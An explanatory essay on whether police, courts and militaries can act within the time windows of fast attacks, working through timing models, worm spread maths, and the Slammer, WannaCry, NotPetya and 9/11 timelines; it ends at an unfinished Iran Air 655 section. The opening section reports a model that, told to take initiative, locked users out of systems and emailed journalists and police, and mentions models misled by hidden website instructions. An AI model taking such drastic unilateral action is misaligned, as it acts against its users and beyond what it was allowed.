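# Fast AI and automated threats against the decision times of police, courts and militaries

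## How to compare the speed of a threat with the speed of an institution

In most countries, the police, courts and armed forces hold nearly all the lawful power to use force against an attacker. After a warning, they need time to check it, get approval and travel before they can act. Whether their response protects anyone depends on how long the attack lasts. If an intruder reads a ministry's email for a year, the police have plenty of time to act once somebody notices. A worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer without a person directing each step, may have done its damage before anyone reports it. AI affects the speed of both attack and response, because attackers use it to automate intrusions and defenders use it to detect them.

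Suppose a medical supplier runs an AI system to watch its own network. At two in the morning, the system finds signs in the supplier's connection to a hospital that an intruder is moving through the hospital's computers and preparing to encrypt them all for ransom. The hospital is a third party that neither owns the AI system nor asked for its help. The system could probably break into the foreign server that controls the intrusion and shut it down, but its rules forbid that. It may send the police an alert with the evidence, and then it has to wait. The question is whether anyone with the power to act will do so before the encryption starts.

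People who want such a limit mostly worry that the system may be wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, listed among the risks that a model misunderstands its task or is misled by a third party's malicious instructions hidden in a website. A mistaken attack may take down an innocent person's server, which is worse than wasting an officer's night on a false alert. Models have also overreached in tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press* quotes the developer's account of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. When a user was involved in serious wrongdoing and the prompt told the model to take initiative, it would lock users out of systems or send bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. Critch (2022) raised a political worry in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*,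 arguing that a laboratory planning to destroy other people's AI hardware on its own would frighten its rivals into haste and need staff willing to violate property law and state borders. Critch preferred to spread any such drastic step over many institutions, and accepted that coordinating them is harder.

### The timing test

The *threat window* is the time from the start of an attack until nobody can prevent the harm or usefully limit it any more. Against it stand three delays. *Detection time* runs from the start of the attack until someone able to raise the alarm recognises it. *Authorisation time* runs from the alarm until a person or body with legal power approves a response. *Execution time* runs from the approval until the response takes effect. The three together make up the *response latency*, and a response arrives in time only if

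detection time + authorisation time + execution time < threat window.

Researchers who study epidemics and other crises use a comparable three-stage model. If a threat appears in a log but nobody has understood the entry, the detection time is still running. Checks made after somebody raises an alert count as part of authorisation, and they can be considerable. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sketches a procedure for the narrower case of a machine that reports on the company that made it. The report goes through an authorised channel, somebody screens it for consistency, and it normally goes first to the company's own compliance office. An urgent report may go straight to an outside auditor or a regulator, which saves a step, but somebody still screens it.

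The hospital example can be worked through with invented numbers. The intruder needs ten hours from first entry to encryption. Without the supplier's AI system, staff notice after 16 hours, a judge takes four hours to approve action against the controlling server, and the police take two hours to carry it out.

| Case | Detection | Authorisation | Execution | Latency | Against a 10-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
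| As it stands | 16 h | 4 h | 2 h | 22 h | 12 hours late |
| Authorisation halved | 16 h | 2 h | 2 h | 20 h | 10 hours late |
| AI alert after 5 hours | 5 h | 4 h | 2 h | 11 h | 1 hour late |
| AI alert and authorisation halved | 5 h | 2 h | 2 h | 9 h | in time |

In the second row, halving the authorisation time does not change the outcome. Even if the judge signed instantly, the response would still take 18 hours, while the threat takes ten. In the last row, the same two hours determine the outcome because the AI system has already cut the detection time.

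Detection seems to take a very long time in many real intrusions. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched a public database of disclosed breaches and found 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days. A few very long cases raise that average, and victims discovered about 23% of the attacks within 20 days. Only five incidents had an exact time for how long the attackers took to get data out, and four of those also had an exact discovery time. In all four, the attackers got data out before the victims discovered the attack. In one case they took two days and discovery took 15, and in another they took two months and discovery took a year. The sample is tiny and includes only breaches that became public, but a quicker warrant could not have saved the data in any of these four cases.

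The same paper opens with the opposite situation. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked the plane and told ground control himself, so detection took almost no time. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss escort because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. Faster detection or approval would not have provided an escort.

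### Time-based security

The inequality has a history in computer security. The security writer Winn Schwartau published a version of it in *Time-based security explained* (1998) and developed it in a book, *Time Based Security*, which traces the idea to conversations with Bob Ayers, formerly of the US Defense Information Systems Agency, and to a number of drawings on napkins in Warsaw. His target was the habit of buying ever stronger barriers when nobody could measure how strong they were. Time, at least, one can measure. His formula is

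P > D + R,

where P is the time for which the protection holds, D the time to detect an attack and R the time to react. Trade writers still teach it: Peer to Peer (2025), a magazine on legal technology, takes a bank whose alarm needs two minutes to alert the police and whose police need five minutes to respond. Such a bank has to hold out for more than seven.

Often the protection doesn't delay an attacker at all. Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window, which robbers can break through with one hammer blow, so P is zero. The alarm registers the blow within a second. Dialling the police, checking that the call looks real and calling out a car take 20 seconds each, and the car then needs at least a minute to arrive. When P is zero, D + R equals what he calls the exposure time, E, which here is about 121 seconds. The owner can then estimate how much jewellery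 a person could carry off in that time, and an insurer can price the potential loss.

Schwartau's network example gives a different result from the hospital one. An intrusion detector detects the attack in ten seconds, notifying staff takes two minutes, getting someone to where they can act takes five, and the repair takes two. Detection makes up less than 2% of the total of nine minutes and ten seconds, so money spent on a faster detector would be wasted. He admits that five minutes is optimistic, since staff may be at lunch, away for the weekend or on a plane, and says that notification alone can take up to 64 hours.

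With two adjustments, his formula fits public institutions. The first is to P, which in the shop example counts only the time the window holds. The robbers then need two minutes inside, and police who arrive during those two minutes are in time, so the threat window includes this working time. Farhang and Grossklags similarly define protection time as the time the attacker needs to carry out the attack successfully.

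The other concerns permission, which Schwartau leaves out of his breakdown of R because he wants it settled beforehand. Management agrees in advance that when the network administrator detects condition A, he takes reaction B and calls the managers, lawyers and police afterwards. Schwartau had seen companies come to a virtual halt during an attack because they had no such policy. A company can grant itself this standing permission, but a police force usually cannot write its own warrants, so authorisation needs a separate term.

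### The critical detection point

Engineers who guard nuclear material had worked on the same problem two decades earlier. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), from the American national laboratory Sandia, presented a way to estimate the probability that guards respond in time to interrupt an intruder. The method was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. Later Sandia courses base it on *timely detection*, the principle that an alarm counts only if it comes early enough for guards to interrupt the intruder. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007) defines the *critical detection point* as the last sensor or other means of detection on the intruder's path at which the guards' response time is still shorter than the time the intruder needs to finish.

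To find the point, one starts at the end of the attack and counts backwards. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a set of training slides, has an example with guards who need 100 seconds:

1. Climbing out over the fence takes the thief 10 seconds, so an alarm at the start of the climb leaves 10 seconds.
2. Crossing the open ground to the fence takes 30 seconds. An alarm at the start of the crossing leaves 40.
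3. Getting out through the emergency exit takes 10 seconds, which brings the count to 50.
4. Defeating the tie-downs that hold the material takes 60 seconds, which brings it to 110.

The count passes 100 only at the tie-downs. If the alarm sounds as the thief starts on them, the guards have ten seconds to spare. Even if an alarm on the emergency exit is perfectly reliable, the guards will arrive after the thief has left the room.

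A longer example in the same slides shows how a site can move the point. Five armed attackers use a ladder on top of a truck to cross the fence, blow open two doors, load two containers and leave in 155 seconds. The guards need 140 seconds from the alarm. The vibration sensors on the fence will very probably miss the ladder. The sensor on the building's door will very probably catch the break-in, but by then the attackers need only 100 more seconds. The upgrade adds cameras, a second hardened door, and container restraints that take a minute to cut. The guards still need 140 seconds, but the attack now takes 240, with 160 left when the attackers get through the doors, so the alarm there comes in time. The cameras help guards judge whether an alarm is real, and *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (Rodriguez, 2007) includes that judgement in the time that must remain after an alarm.

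The Sandia method uses probabilities because sensors sometimes miss intruders. The probability of interruption is the cumulative probability of detection up to and including the critical point. If two independent sensors on that stretch each catch half of all intruders, it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, and adding a perfect sensor just after the critical point does not change it. Matter then multiplies this by the probability that the guards gain control of the attackers once they arrive, since arriving in time is necessary but not sufficient. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) uses the same measures to compare ways of assessing computer and physical security together.

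The hospital also has a critical detection point. Authorisation and execution take six of the ten hours, so the alert has to come within the first four. The AI system was good, but it raised the alert after five hours, which was an hour too late.

### Defensive force and self-protection

The only response considered so far is action against the foreign server. This is *defensive force*, meaning coercive action against another party's body, property or computers to stop an attack. But owners who protect their own systems by patching a program, blocking traffic or switching off a machine need no warrant or order, so authorisation takes only as long as reaching the right manager.

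In Times Higher Education, Schwartau mentions two such reactions. The defender can filter out the internet address that the attack comes from, or draw the intruder into a "honey pot", a decoy system for monitoring what the intruder does. Both happen on the defender's own network. Breaking into the computer at the other end of the connection would be force, and its owner may well be another victim whose machine the attacker has taken over.

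An institution that is too slow to use force may still be able to pass on a warning in time. In the hospital example, the police receive the AI system's alert at hour five and telephone the hospital. If the call takes half an hour to reach a technician and the technician takes another half hour to disconnect the affected machines, the response is complete at hour six, four hours before the deadline. The route through the judge ends at hour eleven, an hour after the deadline. However, the hospital cannot treat patients well without its computers, and the intruder keeps the server and can attack another hospital the next day.

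### Threats that strike once and threats that double

The thieves in the Oak Ridge examples and the hospital's intruder each carry out one attack on one target. The response to such a threat has a deadline. A response that comes a minute before the deadline prevents the harm about as well as one that comes an hour before, but one that comes a minute late prevents none of it.

A worm or an epidemic has no single deadline. Its *doubling time*, T, is the time in which it doubles the number of machines or people affected. If it starts with N₀ of them, then after a time t it has reached

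N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

If a worm starts on one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every hour, it will be on about 1,000 computers after ten hours and about a million after twenty. Responders who stop it two hours sooner will find a quarter as many infected computers. This is true at any point until the worm begins to run out of computers to infect and its growth slows.

Defining a threat window here requires choosing a number of infected machines beyond which a response no longer usefully limits the harm. Suppose the responders can clean at most 64,000 machines. The worm infects that many after about 16 doublings, so the window is 16 hours. If authorisation and execution together take six hours, the worm doubles six times between the alarm and the response, so somebody has to raise the alarm while at most 64,000 / 2⁶ = 1,000 machines are infected. This is the critical detection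 point expressed as a number of machines. If authorisation and execution take seven hours, it falls to 500. Slow approval therefore makes detection harder, because the detector has to recognise the worm when fewer machines are infected.

The doubling time matters even more. If the worm doubles every half hour, the window shrinks to eight hours, and with the same six-hour delay someone has to notice the worm by the time it has infected only about 16 machines worldwide. Slammer, a 2003 worm, at first doubled within seconds.

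## The Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya worms: ten minutes, an afternoon, a day

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, which was Friday evening in California. It attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server through a flaw that a researcher had found in July 2002. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, so owners had had about six months to install it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports at least 75,000 infected machines and estimates that the worm reached over 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second.

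### A worm in one packet

The flaw was a buffer overflow. SQL Server copied an incoming message into a stretch of memory that was too short for it, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory in a way that let an attacker make the computer run new instructions. Slammer's instructions took up only 376 bytes. With the addressing information, the whole attack was 404 bytes and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which the internet carries data. A vulnerable computer that received the packet immediately began running a short loop that generated a random internet address and sent a copy of the packet there.

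Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in July 2001, also picked its targets at random. But its protocol required the sender to request a connection and wait for an answer. Most random addresses never answer, so Code Red spent most of its time waiting, even though each copy tried about a hundred addresses at once. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues put its rate at about six probes a second per machine in their slides, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. Slammer's protocol required no answer, so an infected machine could send probes as fast as its internet connection allowed. Infected machines averaged about 4,000 probes a second early on, and the researchers' sensors recorded one at 26,000. The number of machines infected with Code Red took about 37 minutes to double, some 260 times as long as with Slammer.

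### The model of random scanning

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had worked out the mathematics from Code Red the year before. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and a the share of them that the worm has already infected. K is the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the very start, when nearly all the others are still clean. Later, a share a of the vulnerable machines it hits already have the worm, so it adds only K(1 − a) new ones per hour. There are Na infected machines, so in a short time dt the worm infects

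N da = (Na) K (1 − a) dt

more. Dividing by N dt gives da/dt = K a (1 − a), and the solution is the logistic curve

a(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))),

where T is the time at which half of the vulnerable machines have the worm. Well before T the curve is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K. After T it flattens, because most probes that reach a vulnerable machine are wasted on one that already has the worm.

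K depends on how many vulnerable machines there are. The internet's address system at the time had 2³² addresses, so a random probe hits a vulnerable machine with probability N/2³², and a worm that sends r probes per unit of time has K = rN/2³². If owners patch half of the vulnerable machines, the worm takes twice as long to double. Something like this happened to Code Red, which switched itself off at midnight UTC after its first day and came back on 1 August. Staniford and his co-authors fitted K = 1.8 per hour to the first outbreak and 0.7 to the second, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the machines in between. (In this formula, 1.8 per hour gives a doubling time of 23 minutes, not 37. The two research groups don't agree on the figure, but on either one Code Red was more than a hundred times slower than Slammer.)

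Slammer takes about 16 doublings (log₂ 75,000) to go from one infected machine to 75,000. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, that is about 140 seconds. Growth slows as uninfected machines run out, but this adds little time. By the logistic formula, 90% of the machines are infected after about 165 seconds.

The real worm took longer because it clogged the networks it travelled on. At 4,000 probes a second each, 75,000 infected machines would have sent 300 million a second, but the measured peak, about three minutes after the start, was 55 million a second. Infected machines behind the same link competed for its capacity, and one infected server could often send more than its whole site's connection could carry. Some routers and switches crashed under the load. Later infections therefore added much less to the spread than early ones. The ten-minute figure is an estimate from the overall scanning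 rate, because the sensors detected a machine only once it happened to probe their addresses and could not show when it had been infected.

### Three minutes and thirty minutes

Suppose an official needs three minutes to approve a response, about the length of a quick telephone call, or thirty minutes, the length of a short meeting. At the initial rates, this many doublings fit into the decision:

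| Time to decide | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 21 doublings | 0.08 doublings (6% more machines) |
| 30 minutes | 212 doublings | 0.8 doublings (75% more machines) |

The figures in the Slammer column soon become unrealistic because the worm runs out of machines to infect after about 16 doublings. In the model, if a call begins when the first machine is infected, nearly all the machines are infected by the time it ends.

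The critical detection point is just as unfavourable. Suppose a government wanted to limit Slammer to 7,500 machines, a tenth of those it infected, and could act within one minute of the alarm. The number of infected machines would double seven times in that minute, so somebody would have to recognise the worm when it had infected only 56 machines, about 50 seconds after its release. If acting took three minutes, the alarm would have to come before the release.

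Code Red left far more time. Doubling every 37 minutes, it would grow from one machine to 360,000 in about eleven and a half hours, and the actual outbreak lasted about 14. That was long enough for institutions to hold several meetings, yet nobody halted the worm. Staniford and his co-authors wrote that people had so far identified such worms mainly through informal discussion on a few mailing lists, which took hours at a minimum. Some administrators blocked the worm's traffic by hand to protect their own networks, but removing the flaw from most of the infected hosts took sixteen days. Faster approval would have done little, because detection and repair used up the time.

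### Who could act against Slammer

Network operators responded to Slammer quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking all packets addressed to the port, or numbered entry point, that the worm used. Weaver and his co-authors date the substantial response to two or three hours after the outbreak began. Slammer was easy to filter because hardly any critical traffic used the same port. Filtering out a worm that attacked ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm.

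Filtering did not limit the number of infections, which was already near its maximum, but it did relieve the congestion. This mattered because Slammer carried no destructive code and nearly all the damage came from its traffic. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and trouble with the data-entry terminals of the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. Slammer thus had two threat windows. The infection window closed within minutes, but the congestion window stayed open for hours, and ordinary administrators acted within it. If the worm had erased disks, only the infection window would have mattered.

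Police, courts and armed forces could probably have done nothing in Slammer's first ten minutes. Once released, the worm needed neither its author nor a controlling server, so an arrest or a seizure in the first minute would not have stopped it. In any case, nobody identified the author or the first infected machine. Defensive force could have targeted only the infected computers, which belonged to victims in dozens of countries. Some individuals had tried roughly this in 2001 against Code Red II, a separate worm, by entering infected computers through a back door it left open. Staniford and his co-authors doubted the method, since a worm can close the hole it came in through.

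### How fast a defence would have to be

Slammer was cruder than worms researchers had already described. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had proposed a "Warhol worm", whose author first prepares a list of 10,000 or more promising targets. Each copy passes half of its list to the next machine it infects, so the worm skips the slow early stage of spreading. The copies then divide up the rest of the address space instead of probing at random. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, this worm infected practically all of them in about 15 minutes.

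They also described a "flash worm", which starts with a list of nearly every machine that might be vulnerable. If every copy infects ten others from its part of the list, the worm can reach three million servers in seven generations, which they estimated would take less than thirty seconds. After Slammer, Staniford, Moore and colleagues concluded in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* that the earlier estimate was far too long. Their simulated single-packet worm reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds.

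The 2002 paper also describes a slower kind of worm, which may be harder for institutions to deal with. A "contagion" worm waits until an infected machine exchanges data with another in normal use and then copies itself across, so it makes no unusual connections. At one university, 5,800 computers running a file-sharing program had connected to some nine million outside addresses in one month, so a worm in that program could have infected millions of machines in weeks. A court can act within weeks, but only if somebody has noticed the worm, which would be very hard to do.

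Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a conference paper from 2003, asked how quickly any defence would have to react. They simulated a worm with Code Red's speed and 360,000 vulnerable machines, and at first assumed that every computer on the internet took part in the defence. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% after 24 hours, with 95% certainty. The result depended on the method:

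- With address blacklisting, participants refuse all traffic from machines known to have the worm. This worked only if they learned of each infected machine within 20 minutes, because every new victim needs a new entry on the list.
- With content filtering, participants drop any packet that contains the worm's characteristic code. They had two hours, because one signature covers every copy.

Content filtering had to start within two minutes to work against a simulated worm that probed at 100 times Code Red's rate. By the formula for K, that worm doubles every 8.3 seconds, which is very close to Slammer's rate. Weaver and his co-authors wrote that the real worm had left less time to act, between 30 seconds and a minute. The simulated two minutes run from the first infection to the working filter, so they have to include detection and, if a government wants to approve the filter, the approval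 as well.

In the simulation, filtering quickly was not enough if some networks did not take part. When the 100 best-connected networks all filtered, they covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red still got through the remaining 0.3% and infected at least 18% of the vulnerable machines within a day, even if the filters started in under a second. Against Code Red itself, the 40 best-connected networks could hold infections below 5% if they reacted within two hours. They would have to agree on this beforehand and across borders.

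Moore, Shannon and their co-authors concluded that containment had to be automatic. An automatic system needs permission to act in advance, and Schwartau wanted companies to settle that before an attack. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver proposed a public body modelled on the American Centers for Disease Control, with sensors across the internet and devices that could block a worm's traffic. They wrote that no existing institution had the authority to install such a system, and left open who would control it and who would be liable when it blocked the wrong traffic.

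### WannaCry, 12 May 2017

WannaCry was both a worm and ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment for the key. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using a leaked attack tool that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017. The attack came on Friday 12 May and hit England's National Health Service (NHS) hard, though the NHS was not a specific target.

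The NHS times below come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) and *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), an official review by the health system's chief information officer. WEIS Radio's *A timeline of the WannaCry cyberattack* adds the first reports from Spain. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported the first lookups of a web domain whose name was written into the worm. The remaining entries come from *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), in which Marcus Hutchins, a British malware researcher, described his part the next day.

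| British time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:24 am | First lookups of the domain |
| Morning | The Spanish telephone company Telefónica reports an attack; by late morning the first NHS hospital trusts do too |
| About 1:00 pm | NHS Digital, the service's IT body, alerts the Department of Health after reports from four trusts |
| 1:06 pm | NHS England's emergency team receives its first notice |
| About 2:30 pm | Hutchins returns from lunch, obtains a copy of the worm and soon afterwards registers the domain |
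| 4:00 pm | 16 trusts have reported attacks; NHS England declares a major incident |
| 4:55 pm | NHS Digital sends out a technical description and advice |
| 5:00 pm | NHS England joins a briefing with the Health Secretary |
| About 6:30 pm | Hutchins learns that his registration has stopped the ransomware |
| 6:45 pm | Officials decide that NHS England will lead the response |

Hutchins was on holiday that week. He saw reports from hospitals all over the country on a threat-sharing platform run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and inferred that something other than email was spreading the infection. When he ran a copy of the worm on a test machine, it tried to contact an unregistered domain. He registered it, as he had done with several thousand such domains in the previous year. His company routinely pointed them at a "sinkhole", a server that records which infected machines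 make contact, so that somebody can notify the victims.

WannaCry tried to reach the domain before encrypting anything, and shut down if it succeeded. Hutchins thinks the programmers meant this as a check for test environments, some of which answer every request, including requests for addresses that don't exist. Once the domain was registered, every new copy of the worm that could reach it shut down as if it were in such an environment.

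Hutchins didn't know this for some hours. A colleague who examined the code that evening first told him that the registration had set off the encryption. Then he saw a message from another researcher, Darien Huss, who had concluded the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm with the domain reachable, and nothing happened. He blocked the domain and ran it again, and it encrypted his test machine, which confirmed Huss's conclusion. Both official reviews date the "kill switch" to the evening, which is closer to when people understood it than to when it took effect. Hutchins gives no exact time for the registration, but it came between six and ten hours after the first lookups.

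By then the damage was already large. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 230,000 infected computers in at least 150 countries within a day. In England, the worm locked 34 of 236 hospital trusts and 595 doctors' practices out of devices. Five hospitals diverted emergency patients, and NHS England estimated that about 19,000 appointments were lost. Hutchins's registration protected machines that the worm reached later, but it decrypted none of those already locked. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) explains that the later machines caught the worm without suffering the full disruption. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Hutchins argues that attacks ran at machine speed long before generative AI, and cites an estimate of 3 to 16 million computers reached in total, against a couple of hundred thousand encrypted.

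### What officials did that afternoon

Hutchins's response involved almost no delay for authorisation. Nobody owns an unregistered domain, so registering one takes no one's property and needs no warrant. It also involves no force, so a rule against using force, even defensively, would not have prevented it. Any police force or security agency could have done the same once it had found the domain in the code.

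The NCSC's platform alerted him, and its staff made sure that nobody mistook his sinkhole for a criminal server. The FBI and the volunteer group ShadowServer helped to notify victims outside Britain. The alert seems to have been the most valuable official contribution that day.

The NHS was slower, taking almost three hours from the first notice at 1:06 pm to declare a major incident and five hours and 39 minutes to settle who was in charge. The National Audit Office found that the Department of Health had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it locally. Staff called NHS England, NHS Digital and the local police, and many could not use email because the worm had disabled it or they had switched it off themselves. The worm locked out 34 trusts, and another 46 reported disruption. Some of those 46 had shut down systems on their own initiative because no central advice had reached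 them in time. This was reasonable and needed no one's approval, but some of them had to go back to pen and paper.

Police and armed forces could have achieved little by using force during those hours. They did not know who had released the worm, and it spread without instructions from its makers, so an arrest would have served justice later but would hardly have slowed the worm.

Hutchins was also lucky that no variant without the domain check spread as widely as the original, because the main defence left would have been to patch or disconnect every vulnerable machine. He warned the following day that the attackers could delete the check. New variants appeared within three days, but with different domains in place of the old one. Another researcher, msuiche (2017), registered one of these domains and stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from passing the variant on. Check Point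 registered another (Check Point Research, *WannaCry*, 2017).

Microsoft released the patch 59 days before the WannaCry attack, and NHS Digital sent trusts alerts about it in March and April. Smart found that none of the 80 affected NHS organisations had applied the patch as advised. NHS Digital had no power to order them to. It had inspected the computer security of 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it could not make them fix the problems either. So a lack of legal authority did matter in the WannaCry case, but the missing authority was over the health service's own computers, in the weeks when there was still plenty of time to patch them.

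### NotPetya, 27 June 2017

NotPetya struck Ukraine six and a half weeks later and reached companies around the world within the day. Unlike WannaCry, it entered networks through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many firms used for their taxes. The attackers had taken over the program's update system and sent the worm to customers as an official update. Inside a network, it spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and collected passwords from the memory of infected machines. With an administrator's password it could enter computers that had the patch, so one unpatched machine could be enough to bring down an otherwise patched network. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no working way to restore the files.

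Within a single network, NotPetya was about as fast as Slammer had been on the whole internet. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that it took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and part of a Ukrainian transport hub in 16. At the shipping company Maersk, staff ran through the offices telling colleagues to unplug their machines. Disconnecting the company's whole global network took more than two hours, over 150 times as long as the worm took to bring down the bank's network, even though staff needed no permission from any authority.

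The police had time to act before the NotPetya attack. The security company ESET found that the attackers had put a back door into M.E.Doc updates as early as April 2017, about ten weeks earlier. The police would have had a single target, an update server in Ukraine whose owner had no wish to spread malware. They could have obtained an order and seized it, or telephoned the owner, but nobody raised the alarm. Ukrainian police did seize the company's servers on 4 July, a week after the attack, and the interior minister said that this had prevented a second one.

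The armed forces needed to know whom to act against. On 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, the British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020, more than three years after the attack. The governments may have been sure before they spoke, so 233 days is an upper limit on the time they needed. But even if they had been sure in an hour and willing to strike back at a nuclear power over a computer worm, the Ukrainian bank's machines would already have been gone for 59 minutes.

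## Aircraft on 11 September 2001 and in the Gulf in 1988: too slow and too fast

Air defence is one of the few fields in which states prepare to use lethal force within minutes. Fighter pilots wait near armed aircraft, and the captain of a warship may fire in self-defence without asking a court or a minister. Yet on 11 September 2001 American air defenders were too late to intercept any of the four hijacked airliners. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired quickly enough at an approaching aircraft in the Persian Gulf, but it was an Iranian passenger flight with 290 people on board.

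### Four hijacked flights

Civilian controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tracked the four flights, but the fighters belonged to NORAD, the air defence command that the United States shares with Canada. NORAD's north-eastern sector had two bases to call on, with two ready fighters at each. The times below come from *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the official 9/11 Commission report.

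| Flight | Hijacking | First notice to the military | Crash | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | about 8:14 | 8:38 | 8:46, World Trade Center | Authorisation and execution |
| United 175 | 8:42 to 8:46 | 9:03 | 9:03, World Trade Center | Detection, then authorisation |
| American 77 | 8:51 to 8:54 | 9:34, as "lost" | 9:37, Pentagon | Detection |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:07 | 10:03, field in Pennsylvania | Authorisation |

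Under the official procedure, FAA headquarters had to ask the Pentagon's command centre for fighters. The command centre then sought approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense, and the order went down NORAD's chain of command. The planners had assumed hijackers would want to land somewhere, so the fighters were only supposed to follow the airliner from five miles behind.

A controller in Boston recognised the hijacking of American 11 just before 8:25, about 22 minutes before the crash, when he heard a hijacker speaking to the passengers over the radio. His managers first reported it within the FAA, then broke with procedure and called the military themselves, reaching the NORAD sector at 8:38. General Larry Arnold also bypassed procedure by telling the sector commander to launch and "get authorities later". The launch order came at 8:46, within a minute of the crash.

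Even instant approval would probably not have got the fighters to New York in time. They took seven minutes to get airborne from a base 153 miles away. At the speed they flew later that morning, 115 miles in 12 minutes, the trip would have taken 16 minutes. They would have arrived 23 minutes after the alarm, about a minute late, and without permission to shoot.

The alarm itself came late for United 175. Its controller was also searching for American 11, and for four minutes he did not notice that United 175's identification code had changed. At about 8:55 a manager in New York learned of the suspected hijacking and tried to tell the regional managers, who were discussing another hijacked plane and refused to be disturbed. United 175 hit the South Tower eight minutes later.

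American 77 turned around, and for eight minutes the software used by controllers in Indianapolis did not display its radar track. The controllers believed it had crashed, and they searched to the west while it flew east for 36 minutes. The NORAD sector learned that the flight was missing only because its staff happened to call the FAA about something else. Three fighters from Langley in Virginia, the ready pair and a spare, were already in the air. NORAD had launched them because of a false report that American 11 was still flying, and a standard flight plan had sent them out over the ocean. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

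The FAA detected the hijacking of United 93 quickly. The controller in Cleveland heard screaming at 9:28 and a bomb threat at 9:32, and headquarters knew by 9:34. At 9:36 Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base, but was told that people far higher up had to decide. At 9:49 the FAA's command centre raised the question with headquarters again, and an official there replied, "Oh, God, I don't know." Nobody at headquarters requested fighters in the 29 minutes they had to do so.

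### The order that never reached the pilots

Only the president or the secretary of defense could order the military to shoot down an airliner. The 9/11 Commission traced the order as follows:

- **10:10 to 10:15.** A military aide tells Vice President Dick Cheney, in the shelter under the White House, that a hijacked aircraft is 80 miles away. Cheney authorises fighters to engage it. He and President George W. Bush later said that Bush had already agreed to this by telephone.
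- **10:14 to 10:19.** An officer at the White House repeatedly passes the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre.
- **10:18.** Cheney calls Bush, who confirms it.
- **10:31.** General Arnold has it sent through NORAD's messaging system, and the north-eastern sector reads it.
- **Afterwards.** The sector's commander does not pass it on because he is unsure what it implies. Two of his officers hold it back because they do not know how the pilots should act on it.

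Cheney's chief of staff said that Cheney took about as long to authorize shooting down the plane as a batter takes to decide to swing. The authorization then took at least a quarter of an hour to reach the sector and never reached the Langley pilots over Washington, whose only orders were to identify aircraft. The plane, United 93, had already crashed. The Commission estimated that without the passengers' revolt it would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, before the sector had any authority to shoot. NORAD officials insisted that they would have stopped it, but the Commission doubted this.

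A second group of fighters had the opposite instructions. The Secret Service had asked the Air National Guard at Andrews, near Washington, for help, and pilots who took off there at 10:42 or later could decide for themselves when to fire. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about these fighters that morning.

At about 10:30 the shelter received a report of another hijacked plane five to ten miles away, and Cheney again ordered fighters to "take out" the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. Each time he gave the order that morning, the target had already crashed or was harmless. If the order had reached the fighter pilots as fast as he believed, it would have saved nobody and might have killed the helicopter's crew.

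Controllers and dispatchers could have warned the other pilots without fighters or presidential authority. At 9:07 Boston controllers asked the FAA's command centre to tell aircraft in flight to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that it did so. Ed Ballinger, a dispatcher at United, began sending such warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached United 93 at 9:24, four minutes before the hijackers attacked, and the puzzled captain asked him to confirm it. The passengers learned about the World Trade Center from relatives on the telephone. They voted to fight back and attacked the hijackers at 9:57, and the hijackers crashed the plane about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

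### Iran Air 655

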